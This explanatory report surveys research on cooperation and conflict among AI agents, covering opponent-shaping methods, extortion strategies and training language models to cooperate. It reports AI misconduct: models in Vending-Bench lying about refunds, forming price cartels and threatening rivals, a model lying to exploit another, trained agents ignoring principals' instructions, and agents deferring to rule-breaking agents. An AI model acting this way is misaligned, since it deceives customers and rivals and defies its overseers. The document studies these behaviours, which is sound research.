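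Some conditions from the games also occur in workplaces that use AI agents. Several agents may compete for the same computing time, with a known end point and no way to communicate. Chupilkin's results suggest that each of these conditions could encourage an early attack. A company could easily change some of them, for example by giving its agents a shared message board. It would still need to test the model it uses, because the average of 65 per cent is a poor guide to any single model when one starts a war in 95 per cent of games and another in none.

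The wargames are most relevant to agents whose jobs resemble them. A company might tell an agent to win a bidding war, drive a competitor out of a market or concede nothing in a lawsuit. Such an agent would have a combative role, a rival and a reward for winning, much like the models in Payne's simulated crises.

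## Why does ordinary reinforcement learning lead to mutual defection, and which methods avoid it?

Ordinary reinforcement learning tends to lead to mutual defection because each agent improves its policy as if the other agent's policy were fixed. Defecting earns a higher reward against a fixed opponent, so both agents learn to defect and both receive less than if they had cooperated. Some newer methods avoid this by making an agent consider how its behaviour changes what the other agent learns. These methods can produce cooperation in simple games, but they can also produce agents that bully others. They also do more to prevent conflicts than to end them.

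### How two learners drift into defection

Take the two agents on a shared server, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Suppose first that they have no memory, so A cooperates with probability *p* in every round and B with probability *q*. Weighting the four payoffs by how often each outcome occurs gives A an average reward per round of

1 − *p* + 4*q* − *pq*

Gradient-based training calculates how this reward would change if *p* rose slightly, then moves *p* a small step in the direction that increases the reward. With *q* fixed, the reward changes by −(1 + *q*) for each unit of *p*, which is negative for every possible *q*. A therefore cooperates less, and so does B for the same reason. The table shows what happens if both start at 0.5 and each step is a tenth of the slope.

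| Step | Each agent's chance of cooperating | Each agent's average reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 2.25 |
| 1 | 0.35 | 1.93 |
| 2 | 0.22 | 1.60 |
| 3 | 0.09 | 1.27 |
| 4 | 0 | 1.00 |

The first step would have raised A's reward from 2.25 to 2.48 if B had stayed at 0.5. A gets 1.93 instead because B made the same change. Both would gain if their chances of cooperating rose together, but A controls only its own chance, *p*, and its training treats B's chance, *q*, as part of the environment.

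Memory could help, because B could then reward A's cooperation in the next round. At the starting values, cooperating lowers A's payoff by an average of 1.5 in the current round, and B's cooperation in the next round raises it by 3.5. If A cares equally about both rounds, A gains from cooperating only if B is at least 43 percentage points (1.5 divided by 3.5) more likely to cooperate after A has cooperated than after A has defected. Agents that start by choosing at random are equally likely to cooperate in either case. Learning doesn't change this in A's favor, because as long as A isn't reciprocating, B earns more by defecting whatever A did last time.

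In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) trained agents that could remember the previous round, and those using ordinary reinforcement learning learned to defect regardless of what had happened in it. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) reports that language models trained this way also drift towards greedy play.

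### Apples, wolves and the difficulty of fighting

In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent defects by picking one of two moves. On a real system, it would have to learn how to sabotage a rival, which may be harder than leaving the rival alone. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) at DeepMind designed two games with this difficulty. They called such games sequential social dilemmas because cooperating or defecting takes many steps. Each agent learned on its own and treated the other as part of the environment.

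In the first game, Gathering, two agents earn a point for each apple they collect, and apples grow back after a delay. An agent can also fire a beam, and two hits remove the other agent from the game for a while. Firing earns no points, so the only reason to do it is to have the apples to oneself. After 40 million steps of training, agents fired more often if apples were scarce or if removal lasted longer. When training changed how often they fired, it almost always made them fire more.

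Leibo and colleagues then matched peaceful agents from worlds with plenty of apples against aggressive agents from worlds with few. When the results formed a social dilemma, it was usually a prisoner's dilemma. Two aggressive agents each got some time alone with the apples because they kept knocking each other out, but a peaceful agent facing an aggressive one never did.

DeepMind's *Understanding Agent Cooperation* reports that agents with larger neural networks were more aggressive in Gathering, however scarce the apples were. Hitting a moving rival takes more skill than picking apples, so larger networks learned it better. In the second game, Wolfpack, two wolves chase their prey, and a capture is worth more if both are close by. Wolves with larger networks hunted together more often, because coordinating a hunt is harder than hunting alone. In both games, agents with larger networks did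 more of whichever behaviour was harder to learn. The networks were tiny by today's standards, but something similar might explain why Anthropic's Mythos models were quick both to lock out their rivals and to make peace with them.

In both of DeepMind's games, agents that gave more weight to future rewards defected more readily, even though patience supports cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In Gathering, this was probably because an agent that removes a rival benefits only later, when it has the apples to itself. Patience helps only if the other agent makes its cooperation conditional on being treated cooperatively, and these agents had no method for learning to do that deliberately.

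### LOLA: anticipating the other agent's next lesson

In opponent shaping, an agent instead chooses its behaviour partly to influence what the other agent learns. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's concert example, the Stravinsky lover could always refuse to go to the Bach concert, knowing that a friend who learns by trial and error will adapt.

Foerster and colleagues turned this idea into a learning rule known as LOLA, after the initials of their paper's title. Let *U* be A's average reward and *W* be B's. Let *x* be any number in A's policy, such as its chance of cooperating in some situation, and let *q* be a number in B's policy. LOLA assumes that B is an ordinary learner, so B's next step will change *q* by

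*η* × ∂*W*/∂*q*

where *η* is the size of B's steps and ∂*W*/∂*q* is how fast B's reward rises as *q* rises. A then evaluates its reward after B has taken this step. For a small step, that reward is approximately

*U* + *η* × ∂*U*/∂*q* × ∂*W*/∂*q*

A moves *x* in the direction that increases this total. Foerster and colleagues leave out one complication, which is that *x* also affects how much A benefits from a change in *q*. The direction is then

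∂*U*/∂*x* + *η* × ∂*U*/∂*q* × ∂²*W*/∂*x*∂*q*

The first term is the ordinary gradient. The second multiplies A's benefit from a change in B's policy by A's influence on B's incentive to make that change.

Suppose A cooperates with one probability if B cooperated in the last round and another if B defected. Both probabilities start at 0.5, B cooperates half the time regardless, and *η* is 0.1. A gains 3.5 per unit increase in B's probability of cooperating. Raising A's probability of cooperating after B cooperates increases B's incentive to cooperate by 3 per unit, while raising it after B defects reduces that incentive by 4 per unit.

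| A's chance of cooperating | Ordinary gradient | Added by LOLA | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| After B cooperated | −0.75 | +1.05 | +0.30 |
| After B defected | −0.75 | −1.40 | −2.15 |

The ordinary gradient lowers A's chance of cooperating equally whether B has just cooperated or defected, which leads A to defect in every situation. LOLA raises A's chance of cooperating after B cooperates and lowers it after B defects, so A moves towards tit for tat. Once the gap between the two chances is wide enough, B earns more by cooperating and will start to do so even if it is an ordinary learner.

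This depends on memory. If A had to cooperate with the same probability whatever B had done earlier, LOLA would add −0.35 and make A defect even faster, because B gains more from defecting the more often A cooperates.

### What LOLA achieved, and where it fails

In Foerster and colleagues' version of the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation scores −1 a round and mutual defection −2. Over 50 training runs, pairs of ordinary learners ended with an average of −1.98 and pairs of LOLA agents with −1.06. The LOLA agents' play was consistent with tit for tat 81 per cent of the time, compared with 20.8 per cent for ordinary learners. A LOLA agent also scored higher than an ordinary learner would have against either kind of opponent. So even a developer who cared only about its own agent would have had a reason to use LOLA in this game.

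In another test, two agents collected coloured coins. An agent earned a point for any coin, but if it took one of the other agent's colour, the other agent lost 2 points. LOLA agents chose their own colour about 80 per cent of the time, while ordinary learners ignored colour.

The LOLA agents got these results by reading their opponent's policy directly, including the numbers inside its neural network. A company couldn't normally do this with a competitor's agent. When LOLA agents had to estimate the policy from behaviour, they chose their own colour only about 60 per cent of the time.

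LOLA also assumes that its opponent is an ordinary learner, which is wrong when two LOLA agents meet. *COLA* (2022) calls this assumption "arrogant", since each agent expects to shape the other without adapting in return. It also notes that LOLA can push agents away from outcomes where they should have settled. LOLA was also difficult to keep stable in practice, and *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021) modified the official code partly to make it more stable.

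LOLA is also hard to scale. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) notes that LOLA learned tit for tat with tabular policies, which list a probability for each situation. Piche and colleagues write that with a neural network, the computation grows with the square of the number of parameters, so doubling the parameters quadruples the computation. They consider this impractical for language models, which have billions of parameters.

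### Advantage Alignment

Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, found a way to shape an opponent's behavior without simulating its next learning step. They assume only that the other agent tries to maximize its own reward and is more likely to choose an action the more reward it brings.

Their method uses advantages, which reinforcement learning already calculates. An action's advantage is how much better it turns out for an agent than the agent's average in that situation. Let *a* be A's advantage in the current round and *b* be B's. Ordinary training makes A's action more likely if *a* is positive and less likely if it is negative. Advantage Alignment replaces *a* with

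*a* + *βγSb*

where

*S* = *γa*₁ + *γ*²*a*₂ + *γ*³*a*₃ + …

Here *a*₁ is A's advantage one round ago, *a*₂ its advantage two rounds ago, and so on. The discount factor *γ*, between 0 and 1, gives recent rounds more weight, and *β* sets the strength of the shaping. *S* therefore tracks how well things have been going for A. A becomes more likely to take actions that benefit B if they have gone well, and actions that harm B if they have gone badly.

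For example, suppose A and B have each been cooperating at random half the time, so each expects 2.25 points a round. If A cooperates in the second round, on average A gets 0.75 points less than it expects and B gets 1.75 more. The table shows the resulting signal for A to cooperate when *β* and *γ* are 1, depending on what happened in the first round.

| First round | A's advantage in that round | Added term | Total signal to cooperate |
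|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | +0.75 | +1.31 | +0.56 |
| Only B cooperated | +2.75 | +4.81 | +4.06 |
| Only A cooperated | −2.25 | −3.94 | −4.69 |
| Neither cooperated | −1.25 | −2.19 | −2.94 |

Ordinary training would give −0.75 in every row. With the added term, A learns to cooperate after B has cooperated and to defect after B has defected, which is again tit for tat. Duque and colleagues' agents learned a strategy very close to this. The researchers prove that, under certain mathematical conditions, LOLA's extra term is also a product of the two agents' advantages, so the methods work by the same mechanism.

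The new formula doesn't require second derivatives or access to the opponent's network, but it does require the opponent's advantages, and therefore its rewards, during training. Developers can supply these in a simulation where they control all the agents, and the agent doesn't need them after training.

*Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives a version for larger groups, in which the added term sums the advantages of all the other agents. Duque and colleagues tested the method on a seven-agent game set in an orchard, where apples stop growing back if the agents pick a patch bare. Five copies of their agent shared the orchard with two greedy agents. The best of ten trained agents scored 1.63, and no other method they compared scored above 0.94.

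Other evidence is less favourable. In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) failed to reproduce the prisoner's dilemma result in all six attempts. They had to rebuild the method because no code for that experiment was available, so some detail of their version may have caused the failures. Shaping may also work less well in larger groups. *Learning to cooperate with emergent reputation via multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026) reports that, in a ten-agent game about giving to others, agents that judged one another by experience and gossip did significantly better than agents trained with LOLA or another shaping method.

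### When shaping produces bullies

Opponent shaping can produce unfair results. Lee and colleagues trained a learning rule called DUOS to earn as much as possible over a long series of matches. Against an ordinary learner in the prisoner's dilemma, both agents began by cooperating in about half the rounds. After 50 matches, the ordinary learner was cooperating in 92.9 per cent of rounds and DUOS in 16.4 per cent. When the researchers froze DUOS's policy after the first match, the ordinary learner cooperated in 14.1 per cent of rounds. DUOS's continued policy changes had therefore taught the ordinary learner to cooperate even when DUOS defected. When two copies of DUOS played each other, they ended up cooperating almost all the time.

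Different shaping methods often did badly against each other. In the prisoner's dilemma, most such pairs averaged between 1 and 2 points a round, closer to mutual defection than to mutual cooperation. The results were worse in Chicken, where two drivers head towards each other. Each gets 3 if both swerve and 0 if neither does. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 4. Two shaping methods, M-FOS and SHAPER, had learned to drive straight. When they met, they averaged 0.06 and 0.26 points a round, although either could have had at least 1 by always swerving.

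Lee and colleagues suspect this happened because both methods had trained only against ordinary learners, which give way. Hammond and colleagues' warning about negotiators that practise against too narrow a range of opponents also applies here. An agent trained to shape others would need to practise against agents that don't give way.

### Rewarding agents for the group's total

A simpler remedy is to reward each agent for the sum of both agents' rewards. In the memoryless game, that sum is

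2 + 3*p* + 3*q* − 2*pq*

It rises by 3 − 2*q* for each unit of *p*, which is always positive, so A learns to cooperate whatever B does. If both agents train this way, they reach mutual cooperation without any shaping.

The problem arises when B is selfish. A's incentive to cooperate is strongest when B always defects, because A loses 1 point and B gains 4 when A switches from defection to cooperation. A's reward therefore rises by 3, but A's principal gets nothing. A could in principle raise the total further by punishing B until B cooperated, but an agent that treats B as fixed has no reason to try.

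Duque and colleagues saw this happen in a game about dividing items. Agents trained on the total reward did well with one another but never learned to retaliate against selfish agents, which exploited them. Agents trained with Advantage Alignment also cooperated with one another, but an opponent that always demanded everything could not exploit them.

The two formulas show why. Training on the total replaces *a* with *a* + *b*, so B's interests always count as much as A's own. In Advantage Alignment, *S* sets the weight on B's interests, and that weight is negative if B has been treating A badly. In the four-row example, training on the total would give a signal of +1 to cooperate in every row, even after B had defected against a cooperating A.

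### Leaving a conflict already under way

The shaping methods mainly teach agents to avoid starting a conflict. In the Advantage Alignment example, the signal after mutual defection is −2.94, so A learns to keep defecting. LOLA agents mostly learned to cooperate in the first round, after mutual cooperation, and after a round in which only the other agent had cooperated. After mutual defection, they generally defected again. Two such agents can keep cooperating indefinitely, but if a mistake leads both to defect in the same round, neither has learned to return to cooperation.

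Further training wouldn't necessarily help. Once both agents always defect, each expects 1 point a round and gets exactly that, so their advantages are zero and Advantage Alignment's added term disappears. Duque and colleagues prove that this term disappears at every Nash equilibrium. They present this as a strength because the method won't disturb stable outcomes, but those include permanent mutual defection.

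There are some signs that agents can recover from defection. In one sample game about dividing items, two Advantage Alignment agents began by defecting and gradually came to cooperate. This is better evidence that agents can overcome initial wariness than that they can end a fight in which both sides have already done damage. Both agents had also learned by the same method. Piche and colleagues' language models returned to cooperation in one game once the other side did, but in another a single defection could lead to permanent hostility.

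Agents trained to maximize the group's total reward leave a conflict because their incentive to cooperate is strongest when the other side is defecting. However, they leave by surrendering, and would surrender even if the other side kept attacking.

Ordinary reinforcement learning can occasionally produce agents that escape mutual defection. Duque and colleagues mention a 2023 result by Bertrand and colleagues, in which agents that started with high reward estimates and trained against themselves learned a strategy called Pavlov, which repeats a move that paid well and switches after one that paid badly. Two Pavlov players that have just defected against each other will therefore both cooperate in the next round. But against an opponent that always defects, Pavlov cooperates every other round and averages 0.5 points per round, while the opponent averages 3.

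Agents in these games cannot propose a truce or refer a dispute to a human. They can stop fighting only by cooperating, and the conflict ends only if the other side does the same. To test whether agents learn to leave a conflict, researchers could add these options and start training games after several rounds of mutual defection. Only some of the opponents should be willing to stop, since an agent that met only willing ones might simply learn to give in.

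## What has training language-model agents to cooperate achieved so far?

Training can make language models cooperate in short games without leaving them open to exploitation, and one trained agent can sometimes get a whole team to cooperate. Nobody has shown the same on long tasks with real tools. In the best evidence from longer tasks, training backfired. Anthropic trained a Claude model to do business and resist hostile agents, and found that this contributed to dishonesty.

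### From greed to reciprocity

A language model has absorbed human ideas about fairness before it plays its first game, unlike the untrained networks that most earlier research started with. Piche and colleagues tested whether this knowledge prevents the usual drift into defection. They trained models from three open families, Qwen, Llama and Gemma, with GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning that compares each attempt with other attempts at the same task. Each agent's reward was its own score.

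The agents played three games of ten rounds each. The first was the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The researchers called the moves A and B so that the models would be less likely to recognize the game. In the second, Split No-Comm, two agents claimed shares of hats, books and balls without talking. In the third, Trust-and-Split, they exchanged one message each and then claimed shares of coins. One agent valued each coin at 10 and the other at 1, but they had to talk to find out who had which value.

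In Trust-and-Split, agents earn more on average by cooperating than by both being greedy. If both claim all ten coins, each gets five, but one gains 50 and the other 5 because they value the coins differently. If the agent that values the coins less gives them all up, the other gains 100. Each agent is equally likely to be the one that values them more, so greedy agents average 27.5 a round and cooperative agents average 50.

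Every model ended up greedy in every game. In the prisoner's dilemma, they all started above the greedy payoff and drifted down to it. In the other two games, the models started out less cooperative. Qwen models did better for a while and then collapsed into greedy play, while Llama and Gemma models started badly and became greedy without improving first. In Trust-and-Split, sharing information wasn't enough to make agents cooperate. They honestly told each other which of them valued the coins more, then claimed all the coins anyway.

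A greedy agent can also learn to exploit a stronger model. Piche and colleagues trained a small Qwen model against GPT-5 nano, an OpenAI model that did not learn during the experiment. After about 150 training steps, the Qwen model began to take more than its share, sometimes by lying about which model valued the coins more. The researchers ran this experiment only once because of the expense.

They then tried Advantage Alignment, which gives the other agent's interests more or less weight depending on how it has behaved. To make it practical for language models, they estimated advantages by comparing games with the same random events instead of training a second network to predict rewards. Agents also played about half their games against earlier versions of themselves so they wouldn't get stuck in mutual defection.

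In the prisoner's dilemma, the resulting agents cooperated with one another and lost only the first round to an agent that always defected. In Split No-Comm, they earned about 86 per cent of what full cooperation would have earned them. In Trust-and-Split, they cooperated with cooperative partners and nearly always defected against greedy ones. Agents trained on the sum of both players' rewards did perfectly with one another in Trust-and-Split, but greedy agents fully exploited them.

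A new learner that trained against a fixed Advantage Alignment agent couldn't exploit it and learned to cooperate instead. However, the researchers used only the six agents, out of eight, that had learned to cooperate well. The method failed in the other two runs. All three games had only two players.

### Why a variety of opponents helps

Changing the opponents may make ordinary training produce cooperation. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained agents at Google on a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. The agents were small networks that could remember the whole game, not language models. Each played half its games against another learner and half against a fixed opponent. The fixed opponent had five randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round.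 The agents weren't told which kind of opponent they had.

The agents learned to cooperate with one another under both a standard learning method and a new one that Weis and colleagues designed. Removing the fixed opponents brought back mutual defection, and so did telling the agents whom they were playing.

An agent that meets many kinds of opponent has to identify each one from its behaviour, so it learns to adjust its play during a game, cooperating with opponents that reward cooperation and defecting against those that don't. But because its play depends on how opponents behave, they can also coerce it.

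In 2012, William Press and Freeman Dyson described a strategy for doing this, called extortion. Suppose A cooperates 85 per cent of the time after mutual cooperation, 50 per cent after only B has defected, 27 per cent after only A has defected, and never after mutual defection. If B always defects, it soon gets only 1 point a round. If B always cooperates, it averages about 1.9 and A about 3.7. B therefore does best by cooperating, even though A defects in more than a third of the rounds.

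Two agents that rigidly followed this rule would eventually defect forever, because neither cooperates after mutual defection. But the agents that Weis and colleagues trained could adapt. When the researchers took two agents that had learned extortion and trained them against each other, each pressured the other into cooperating more, both within a game and as training went on. An agent that knows its opponent's identity from the start has no need to adjust during a game, so this pressure does not work on it.

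This may explain why ordinary training failed for Piche and colleagues. Letting their GRPO agents also play earlier versions of themselves made no noticeable difference, probably because past versions of one greedy agent are too similar to teach it to adapt. But the two studies used very different models, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Alexander Meulemans, who worked on the Google study, told VentureBeat that developers could get the same effect with GRPO by varying their agents' opponents, such as by giving them different prompts. The study didn't test this, but it would be a reasonable next experiment. Large models might also respond differently to a fixed number of rounds. The small networks treated 100 rounds much like an endless game, whereas some of the language models in Chupilkin's war game reasoned backwards from a known last round and attacked immediately.

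Another concern is that these agents cooperate because their opponents resist exploitation. When Weis and colleagues trained an agent against a partner that adapted during games but never learned between them, the agent learned to extort that partner. Many deployed language models likewise adapt during an interaction but don't learn between interactions.

### One trained agent among untrained ones

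A company can't train every agent that its own agents will meet. *You Only Align Once* (Hsing, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether one trained agent could persuade its teammates to cooperate. The agents played the Red-Black Game, a prisoner's dilemma between two teams of five. In each of ten rounds, team members speak in turn, then choose the team's move by majority vote. Each team gains 3 points if both cooperate and loses 3 if both defect. If only one defects, it gains 6 and the other loses 6. The stakes rise in three of the rounds, and the last round carries 40 per cent of the points.

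The researchers had Kimi-K2, a large language model, play 10,000 games with instructions to argue for cooperation. They kept examples in which it cooperated and gave principled reasons, and trained the smaller Qwen3-14B to imitate them. They then placed copies of the trained model among ordinary Qwen3-14B agents. The table shows how often teams cooperated in scenarios that weren't used for training.

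| Trained agents out of five | Able to argue | Able only to state their vote |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | |
| 1 | 62% | 38% |
| 2 | 82% | 44% |
| 3 | 89% | 50% |
| 4 | 98% | 50% |

The rows for one and two trained agents are the best evidence of persuasion, because three trained agents can win every vote without persuading anyone. In those rows, stopping the trained agents from arguing removed most of the benefit. The 50 per cent figures are harder to interpret. A majority that always voted to cooperate would have made its own team cooperate in every round, so either the trained agents sometimes voted to defect or the figures include defection by the other team.

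The content of the training mattered. When Hsing and colleagues trained the same model on general reasoning problems instead, a single trained agent raised cooperation only to 41 per cent, and a team of only such agents cooperated 31 per cent of the time.

The number of trained agents a team needs in order to cooperate depends on its size and the scenario. In teams of five playing out a trade war, one trained agent raised cooperation only from 32 to 36 per cent, but two raised it to 72 per cent. In teams of 10 or 15, training 20 per cent of the agents was enough for almost complete cooperation. Hsing and colleagues suggest that arguments spread further in larger teams because more agents hear them and some then repeat them. A trained agent can also influence agents that run on other models. One trained Qwen agent raised cooperation among Llama agents from about 65 to 92 per cent, but had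 a smaller and less consistent effect on Mistral agents.

Persuasion worked much less well when agents met only in pairs. In a simulation called Sugarscape, 100 agents gathered sugar and spice and had to trade to survive. Late in the game, untrained agents completed 18 per cent of the trades they attempted with one another when no agents in the population were trained, 10 per cent when 20 per cent were trained, and 55 per cent when half were trained. Over the whole game, however, training half the population raised the rate only from 35 to 38 per cent. Agents whose early trades failed became more selfish, and unless half the population was trained, they had too few good encounters to reverse this.

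Cooperation also fell when the trained agents left, from 100 to 82.5 per cent in teams that had included three of them and from 93 to 64 per cent in teams that had included one. Cooperation lasted better in scenarios such as a pandemic, where the story gave reasons to cooperate, than in an abstract version of the game. Some of the remaining cooperation may have come from the visible record of past cooperation instead of a lasting change in the agents.

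The same method can spread hostility. One agent trained to argue for defection reduced cooperation in a Llama team from 62 to 13 per cent, so a rival could sabotage a team by planting such an agent in it.

Agents trained to cooperate may also be exploited. Hsing and colleagues removed examples of retaliation from the training data, so they were teaching agents to cooperate whatever the other team did. They measured how often teams cooperated, how many teammates changed their votes, and the two teams' combined score, which is zero when one team loses 6 and the other gains 6. None of these measures shows how much a trained agent lowers its own team's score against determined defectors. Piche and colleagues' test against greedy opponents is more informative about this.

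An agent trained this way may also disregard its instructions. In another Sugarscape test, the researchers told every agent to behave as an exploiter. Trained agents still completed 91.5 per cent of their trades, compared with 21.6 per cent for untrained ones, and 85 per cent of them avoided starvation, compared with 13 per cent. Everyone benefited here because every agent had been trained. But a trained agent might also disobey a principal that had good reason to order it to take a hard line.

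### When toughness came with dishonesty

Anthropic has tried training a model for competition rather than cooperation. According to its May 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.8, it trained the previous model, Opus 4.7, in business skills and in resisting adversarial agents. It found that this training "inadvertently contributed to misaligned behavior including dishonesty", so it left the training out of Opus 4.8. In Vending-Bench, where a model runs a simulated vending-machine business, Opus 4.8 behaved better than Opus 4.7 but fell for more scams and negotiated worse deals.

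*Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), by Andon Labs, which runs the simulation, reports a less complete improvement. Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview had all formed price cartels, lied about paying refunds and used their control over supplies to dictate a rival's prices. Opus 4.8 stopped lying about refunds and using supplies to control rivals' prices. It still fixed prices, but less often. In one case, it agreed to a cartel and raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34 per cent. It also frequently threatened competitors with a price war if they undercut the agreed price.

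Anderson wrote in August that the lying, cartels and threats disappeared once Anthropic removed the training. That claim is too strong for cartels and threats. Anthropic's account is closer to Andon Labs' findings but still more favourable. Anthropic says Andon Labs found no clear instances of the kind of concerning behaviour discussed in earlier system cards. Its account may differ from Andon Labs' because Anthropic was discussing the main version of the simulation, while Andon Labs also tested a version in which models compete with one another.

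Opus 4.8's good behaviour might not last in a setting with no apparent chance of punishment. When it turned down a cartel, it usually cited the risk of getting into trouble, whereas the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had cited ethics. Opus 4.8 also often recognized that it was in a simulation, which could have made it either more willing to collude or more cautious in case there were hidden penalties.

It is hard to say how much of the change came from the training, because Opus 4.7 and 4.8 also differ in other ways. A proper test would compare two copies of one model, one trained with the business material and one without it. Some of the poor business results may also have another cause. Andon Labs found that Opus 4.8 did much better when it reasoned less, perhaps because long reasoning filled its memory and made it discard older information more often.

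Later models also misbehaved. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5 as a step back towards the earlier models. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, Opus 5 paid customers only $8.54 in refunds across six competitive runs, and in one run it reasoned that ignoring refund emails would save money because there was no clear penalty. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 in refunds and still won, so dishonesty wasn't necessary for success. In May, Anthropic was working on new training to improve business skills without the side effects, but if these later models received it, it didn't eliminate them.

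Training agents to cooperate can also have side effects. Anderson reports that OpenAI attributes part of the attack on Hugging Face to training in which agents learned to work as subordinates of a coordinating agent. OpenAI thinks this made them more willing to defer to other agents, including ones that were already breaking the rules. Anderson also warns that agents rewarded for their individual contributions to a group task may learn to claim undeserved credit or hide their work so that others can't copy it.

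### From short games to long tasks

The training games defined cooperation and defection in advance, and the agents saw the result after every round. On a real system, an agent may not realize that it is defecting. In one of Anthropic's experiments, agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity. They flooded it with automated requests, some as often as 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs. To train agents out of this, a developer would first have to notice that frequent requests were the problem and work out which agents' requests had harmed which others.

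Long tasks also make it harder to learn from rewards. Advantage Alignment needs an estimate of how each action affected both agents. The estimate is fairly easy to make after a round with two possible moves, but much harder after a four-hour fight in which each agent has run hundreds of commands and learns only at the end whether its software works. The method might still help if developers scored shorter stretches of the task, though nobody has tested it on anything like Anthropic's shared server.

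Some effects of training carry over to new settings. The agents trained on the Red-Black Game also traded better in Sugarscape, and their presence led untrained agents to contribute more in a game about funding a public good. Anthropic's business training affected honesty as well as bargaining. But developers can't yet predict which effects will carry over. An agent trained to cooperate in games might become more considerate on a shared server, or it might become easier to exploit.

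An agent that could tell hostile partners from honest ones would have less need for a general habit of trust or suspicion. Anthropic tested this ability by having models choose routes using reports from four sources, one of which sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, the accuracy of Sonnet models fell to about 62 per cent, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85 per cent. Mythos 5 was also the best model at getting groups to use information that only one member had, which requires trusting a lone dissenter. So an agent can get better at both resisting lies and trusting a lone dissenter, although the results don't show what training would produce this.

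None of these studies trained agents to exit a conflict, and no published study seems to have done so. The agents could cooperate, defect, trade or make demands, but they couldn't hand a dispute to a human, and the researchers didn't reward them for ending a fight that had already done damage. Hsing and colleagues came closest, because some of their examples showed an agent arguing for cooperation after the other team had exploited it. But the agent learned to keep offering peace and didn't learn to judge whether the offer was safe.

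Mythos 5 nearly always reached a truce on the shared server, even though Anthropic doesn't report having trained it to do so. Some models may therefore already know how to exit conflicts, and training could make them do it more reliably. Developers would still need to prevent rivals from exploiting this by starting fights to win concessions. Some researchers have begun to train models for a related problem by giving them surrogate goals, which draw threats towards something the principal can lose without much harm.

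## Can an agent leave a conflict without rewarding threats?

An agent can leave many conflicts without rewarding threats, but only if what it gives up depends on how the other side behaves. An agent that backs down however the other side behaves gives every rival that knows this a reason to start a fight. This is the strongest objection to training agents to exit conflicts, and it applies even if the rivals aren't malicious and only want to win.

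### What a reputation for backing down costs

Suppose two agents, A and B, want the same server for the night, and each can insist or give way. The payoffs below come from a version of chicken in Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*. Each cell lists A's payoff first, then B's.

| | B gives way | B insists |
|---|---|---|
| **A gives way** | 3, 3 | 1, 5 |
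| **A insists** | 5, 1 | −9, −9 |

If B knows that A always gives way, B will insist, because insisting gets B 5 and giving way gets B only 3. A then gets 1. If B knows that A never gives way, B will give way, because giving way gets B 1 and insisting gets B −9. A then gets 5, so a developer choosing a reputation for its agent would choose one for never giving way.

This advantage shrinks as other developers make the same choice. Suppose a share *s* of A's opponents never give way, and the rest adapt to what they know about A. A stubborn A then averages

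5(1 − *s*) − 9*s* = 5 − 14*s*

while an A that always gives way gets 1 from everyone. Stubbornness is better only while *s* is below 2/7, or about 29 per cent. If half the opponents are stubborn, a stubborn A averages −2, and if all of them are, it gets −9 every time.

Some clashes happen even if neither agent has a reputation. In the equilibrium where both agents choose at random, each insists one time in six, because at that rate insisting and giving way have the same average payoff. They clash in one encounter out of 36, and each averages 2.67 instead of the 3 it would get if both always gave way.

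Refusing every threat has the same weakness. It removes the reason to threaten an agent if rivals learn of the policy in time. But a rival may already have committed to carrying out its threats, or may not believe the agent will refuse. It then does the damage it threatened, and both sides lose. An agent therefore needs a policy between always giving in and always refusing.

### Forgiving mistakes

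Tit for tat handles mistakes badly, though it seems to give agents that meet repeatedly a way to leave a conflict without rewarding threats. The Center on Long-Term Risk lists punishment for defections that never happened as a possible cause of conflict between intelligent agents. It gives the example of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 correctly judged a warning of American missiles to be a false alarm.

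Two agents, A and B, share a server, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. In round 2, a fault in A's software kills one of B's jobs. The table shows what follows if both play tit for tat, and if both play a variant called contrite tit for tat. C means cooperate, D means defect, and A's move and points come first.

| Round | Tit for tat | Points | Contrite tit for tat | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C, C | 3, 3 | C, C | 3, 3 |
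| 2 | D (fault), C | 5, 0 | D (fault), C | 5, 0 |
| 3 | C, D | 0, 5 | C, D | 0, 5 |
| 4 | D, C | 5, 0 | C, C | 3, 3 |
| 5 | C, D | 0, 5 | C, C | 3, 3 |

The tit-for-tat players keep taking turns to retaliate. Another mistake could restore cooperation, but it is equally likely to make both defect every round until the next mistake. If mistakes are rare but never stop, the pair spends a quarter of all rounds in mutual cooperation, a quarter in mutual defection and half in alternating retaliation. Each player averages 2.25 points per round, the same as if both chose their moves by coin toss.

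One remedy is to forgive some defections at random. How many an agent can afford to forgive depends on what a defection gains and what it costs. Suppose A always returns cooperation and forgives a defection with probability *g*. If B defects while A is cooperating, B gets 5 instead of 3, a gain of 2. A retaliates in the next round with probability 1 − *g*. If B has gone back to cooperating by then, retaliation leaves it with 0 instead of 3. B therefore has no reason to defect as long as

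3(1 − *g*) ≥ 2

which means that *g* can be at most 1/3. If two agents each forgive one defection in three, a mistake leads to two retaliations on average before peace returns. They can also escape mutual defection, because each has a one-in-three chance of cooperating in every round.

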